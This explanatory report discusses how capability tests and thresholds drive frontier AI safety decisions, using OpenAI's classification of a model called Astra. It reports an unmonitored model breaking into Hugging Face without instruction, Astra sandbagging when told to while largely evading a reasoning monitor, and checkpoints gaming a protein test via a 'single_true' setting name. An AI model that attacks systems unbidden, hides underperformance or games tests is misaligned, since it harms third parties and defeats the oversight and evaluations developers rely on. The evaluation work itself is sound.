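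Results published two months before the incident support him. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes the scores on ExploitGym, the pass/fail test of 898 software flaws. Mythos Preview exploited 157, GPT-5.5 120 and GPT-5.4 54. Even GPT-5.5's success rate of 13% could be enough for an attacker with many targets. GPT-5.5 had also finished The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, in some of its runs. By the end of May, there was good reason to think that OpenAI's next model could both exploit real flaws and link many steps into a complete attack.

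The tests were weaker evidence that models would succeed against a real company, because AISI's ranges had no active defenders. They also measured what models could do when told to attack, and nobody had told these models to attack Hugging Face. Even an accurate forecast of ability would not have predicted that they would attack without being told to.

Warning signs are also easier to recognise after an incident than before it, and the tests had found the ability in models that already existed. It would have been much harder to predict which model would have it first. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 exploited fewer flaws than the older Opus 4.6, and each exploited fewer than 15. Someone extending the trend from those two models would have expected no improvement, but Mythos Preview exploited more than ten times as many as either.

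## What do measurement limits mean for decisions at a fixed threshold?

A developer has to decide whether each new model is above or below a threshold, even when the score is uncertain and the trend is unclear. Most current rules describe the threshold in words, use test scores as warning signs, and leave the final decision to people.

### How scores become decisions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level opens a new route to such harm. OpenAI requires safeguards before a High model is released. For a Critical model, it also requires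 them during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

OpenAI classes a model as High in biology if it meaningfully helps someone with basic technical training to make a known threat. No test measures that directly, so OpenAI uses automated tests as stand-ins and sets an "indicative threshold" for each one in advance. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and may conclude that the model is not High if its scores stay below these thresholds. If the group needs more evidence, it can ask for slower work such as expert testing or laboratory trials. It then makes a recommendation based on all the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

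The table shows how this worked for biology in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Test | Line for High | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols (108) | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge (60) | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (156) | 36% | 48% | 63% |

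The four thresholds come from the scores of human experts. Astra scored above three of them, so OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. On the hands-on questions, the result depends on how testers score refusals. Counting every refusal as a right answer is deliberately pessimistic, but a milder assumption leads to the same result. The two scores imply that Astra declined 16 of the 60 questions and got 38 of the other 44 (86%) right.

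Astra scored below the threshold on all four of the newer tests for Critical biological ability. OpenAI based three of those thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that they were difficult to set. A threshold can be specified to two decimal places even if nobody is sure it marks the right level of danger.

Other developers also combine numbers with judgment. Anthropic set a numerical cut-off for its 2025 planning trial but did not treat a result just below it as proof of safety. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes "critical capability levels" in words. It adds early-warning tests with an alert threshold, meant to signal that a model might reach the level before the next round of testing.

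The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets no common threshold. Developers define their own risk tiers and add a safety margin. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarises how the company meets the code, calls its cyber tiers measurable, but the upper two are verbal descriptions that closely follow the definitions of High and Critical. As an example of a safety margin, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

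### How OpenAI classified Astra

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened (specially protected against attack), real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. No test score corresponds to "many" or "hardened" in this definition.

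On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, including in training. It took these precautions before anyone knew whether Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

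OpenAI took another 25 days to settle the question. It could not rely on Astra's perfect ExploitBench score, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that version. Astra also solved 10 of 22 tasks in a new test of breaking through software like that in OpenAI's own systems, while Sol solved one.

OpenAI's experts then gave Astra two real targets, a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised the runs but could not offer ideas or steer the research. OpenAI reports that Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts later found that this copy lacked some of the official release's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that release. Astra broke the operating system's protections within 12 hours. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published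 on 1 September, concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later, having judged the new safeguards sufficient.

The expert tests are the most relevant evidence because the targets were real and Astra worked without hints. But they covered only two targets, which is not "many" systems. Irregular's tests covered more kinds of systems, and Astra found unknown flaws in phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Someone who read "many" and "hardened" strictly could have decided that Astra was still below Critical. The classification was a reasonable judgment based on several kinds of evidence rather than a comparison of a single score with a fixed threshold.

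In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, eleven days after it first said that Astra might be Critical.

Acting when a developer "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a level is a good principle because it avoids waiting for proof of danger. But no test of limited size can rule out a level with certainty, so the principle needs a stated degree of confidence. Without one, developers could apply it to almost any model or almost none, depending on how cautious they are. OpenAI also notes that some tests can rule out a level but not confirm it. For example, a model that fails simple hacking tasks is clearly not Critical, but one that solves them may or may not be.

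### Where to put the alarm line

Suppose a test has 20 independent tasks and a model has the same chance of solving each one. A true success rate of 60% would be dangerous, and a rate of 45% would not be. If the alarm goes off at 10 or more solved tasks, a model with a 45% success rate triggers it 41% of the time, and a model with a 60% success rate fails to trigger it 13% of the time.

| Alarm line | 30% model sets it off | 45% model sets it off | 60% model escapes |
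|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 58% | 94% | 0.2% |
| 8 of 20 | 23% | 75% | 2% |
| 10 of 20 | 5% | 41% | 13% |
| 12 of 20 | 0.5% | 13% | 40% |

Lowering the alarm threshold from 10 to 8 prevents most of the missed alarms, but the harmless 45% model then sets off the alarm three times out of four. Reducing both missed and false alarms requires more evidence. With 100 tasks and a threshold of 50, the 45% model would set off the alarm about 18% of the time, and the 60% model would fail to set it off about 2% of the time.

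The best place to set the alarm also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If the tested model is equally likely to be the 45% model or the 60% model, an alarm at 8 is better than an alarm at 10 whenever a missed alarm does more than about three times as much harm as a false one. For an ability that could cause a catastrophe, the ratio is surely much higher than three.

False alarms are still expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and that the company paused some training for about two weeks. A developer that repeatedly takes such measures for harmless models will be tempted to raise the threshold.

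The same article also gives an example of a missed alarm. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as Sol. This is also a capability threshold, set well below Critical.

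### Leaving room for growth

A threshold that catches a dangerous model today may catch the next one too late, so developers need to set it low enough to allow for growth in ability between tests.

Suppose again that danger begins at a 60% success rate, or odds of 1.5 successes for every failure. If the odds could quadruple before the next test, a model's odds today must be below 0.375 (a 27% success rate) to guarantee that its successor stays under 60%. The last column shows the highest alarm line on the 20-task test that would catch a model at that rate at least 90% of the time.

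| Growth in the odds before the next test | Highest success rate today that leaves the next model at 60% | Alarm line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 9 of 20 |
| 2 times | 43% | 6 of 20 |
| 4 times | 27% | 3 of 20 |
| 10 times | 13% | 1 of 20 |

Growth on this scale does happen. Between Sol and Astra, the odds of success rose about fourfold on two of Irregular's suites and tenfold on one group of challenges. A developer that expected tenfold growth in the odds would have to act on a single solved task. A model with a true success rate of only 5% would trigger that response 64% of the time, even though its successor's success rate would be only about 34% after tenfold growth in the odds.

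A very low line on a hard test is therefore a poor early warning. Developers could instead put a line in the middle of the score range on an easier test, which models start to pass well before they become dangerous. Gekker and colleagues recommend including tasks below the capability threshold for this purpose. This approach requires knowing how success on the easier tasks relates to danger, and that relationship may change with the next model.

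The margin also depends on a forecast of growth, and AISI's experience with time horizons shows how quickly such forecasts can fail. Past growth sets a minimum for the margin, but a safe margin may need to be larger. More frequent tests reduce the dependence on forecasts because less can change between tests.

### When ability is gradual and harm is not

A yes-or-no threshold combines the question of how ability rises with the question of how harm depends on ability. Ability may rise gradually, with no jump at the threshold. Harm may also rise gradually with ability, or it may begin at a certain point, such as when an attack first works from start to finish. Evidence that the scoring rule caused a jump in the score is therefore relevant to the first question but not the second.

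For many crimes, harm probably rises gradually as models improve. If criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, raising their success rate from 1% to 2% adds 100 successful attacks, and so does raising it from 10% to 11%, so no particular success rate is special. Skilled attackers can also benefit from a model's partial help long before the model can complete an attack alone. The threshold is then a convention, which people can sensibly choose by comparing the cost of safeguards with the harm they prevent.

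Other harms occur only if every part of the attempt works. A virus that cannot replicate infects nobody, even if its makers came close. One catastrophe that OpenAI plans for is an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software. The first working version could do most of the damage, so going from no successes to one matters far more than going from 100 to 101.

Money can create a similar threshold. If each attempt costs $100 and a success brings in $1,000, attacks become profitable only when more than 10% of them succeed. A small improvement from 9% to 11% could then lead many people to start. But attackers have different costs and expect different rewards, so total harm would probably rise steeply over a range of success rates instead of jumping at one.

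OpenAI's two levels roughly match these two patterns. High covers ability that increases existing kinds of harm, probably gradually, while Critical covers new kinds of harm, for which the first success may matter most. A numerical threshold for High can therefore be somewhat arbitrary without doing much damage, but a misplaced threshold for Critical could fail to prevent that first success.

Harm can also rise sharply while ability improves gradually. In a long attack, success rates multiply across steps, so steady gains at each step can turn a model that almost never finishes into one that often does. Someone who tracked those gains could have predicted the danger, but the latest model is just as dangerous whether or not anyone did.

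A real jump in one skill could also cause little extra harm, for example if a model suddenly learned to exploit flaws reliably but defenders still detected every intrusion. Decision-makers need to know which missing ability currently prevents the harm, and they cannot learn this from a single score.

### Better tests and what they would cost

Testers can report progress and completion together, as OpenAI did for Astra with ExploitBench and ExploitGym, but two numbers give people more freedom to choose the one they like. Gekker and colleagues want experts to argue about thresholds while they design a test, not after they have seen the results. Developers could follow this advice by deciding in advance how they will use each number. For example, the completion rate could determine the safeguards, and the progress score could determine the date of the next test. Testers would also have to record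 the milestones during the runs because, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* explains, relabelling or regrouping results later cannot add evidence that the test did not collect.

A test would stay useful for longer if its items varied widely in difficulty, but hard items are scarce. Irregular's suite of 226 challenges has only seven at the Elite level. Astra solved none of them, but seven failures cannot rule out a true success rate as high as 35%.

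New items also stop being useful quickly. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reports that a security firm's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. A developer that wants a full range of difficulty has to keep paying experts for new tasks. When it replaces old tasks, it must also test some older models on the new ones, or it won't be able to track progress across the change.

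**Upper bounds** would make uncertainty count against the developer. In the 20-task example, the rule could require the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval to stay below 60%. A model that solved 7 tasks would pass, with an upper end of 57%, and one that solved 8 would fail, with 61%. This is the same as an alarm line of 8, but the cutoff changes with the size of the test. With 100 tasks, a model could solve 50 and still pass, so a developer that collects more evidence is allowed a higher score.

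An upper-bound rule would also change how people read results just below a threshold. Astra solved 78% of 41 real debugging problems from OpenAI's research, a score below the company's threshold for High ability in AI self-improvement. The uncertainty interval for that score runs from 63% to 88%, so under the rule OpenAI would have to compare 88% with its threshold.

An upper bound of this kind covers only sampling error, and it holds only if the model is trying. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases for Astra, but nearly all of them for Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this does not show that it underperforms by choice. But OpenAI concluded that it would probably not be able to catch such behaviour reliably, and testing on more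 tasks would not solve that problem.

As on the cyber ranges, testers need a high-budget run as well as one with a fixed token limit. If OpenAI's experts had stopped the browser test after 24 hours, they would have recorded a failure. High-budget runs cost more, especially for weak models that use the whole budget without succeeding. There is also no natural limit to the budget, because an attacker might always spend more than the tester did. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A practical compromise is to publish success rates at several budgets, as OpenAI did for ExploitGym, up to what a particular kind of attacker could afford.

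Testers could report the **smallest detectable change** with almost no effort and without revealing any secret tasks. By the formula used earlier, a 20-task suite with one run per task can reliably detect only differences of about 40 points or more between two models. Ten runs per task would lower this to about 21 points. Decision-makers who know these figures will understand that a finding of "no significant change" doesn't mean the models perform equally.

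*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends working out before a test what a clean result would let the developer claim. If unsafe models gave harmful answers to 1% of prompts and acceptable models to 0.5%, 138 harmless answers in a row would halve the odds that a model is unsafe, and 458 would cut them to a tenth. Both calculations depend on assumptions, such as how closely the prompts are related, and a developer could choose favourable ones. Publishing the assumptions with the result would let others check them.

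Testing intermediate checkpoints would reduce the margin for growth the most. If one extra test splits a fourfold rise in the odds into two twofold rises, the alarm line in the example moves from 3 tasks to 6, and far fewer harmless models reach it. Checkpoint tests can also catch danger before release. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so a test just before release would have come too late. OpenAI's framework already lets the company test a checkpoint if it expects severe risks during development.

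Each checkpoint needs its own preparation and computing time, and repeated testing produces more false alarms. If the alarm is set at 10 successes out of 20, a model with a steady 30% success rate has a 5% chance of triggering it in one test and about a 22% chance of triggering it at least once in five tests. A developer could respond to an alarm by repeating the test with new tasks before stopping training, as long as the model stays under strict security in the meantime.

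Checkpoints can also reveal faults in the tests. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, models had to pick out the working designs from a group of five without being told how many there were. Some checkpoints inferred that there was only one because the name of a setting in the test environment contained "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test, partly for this reason.
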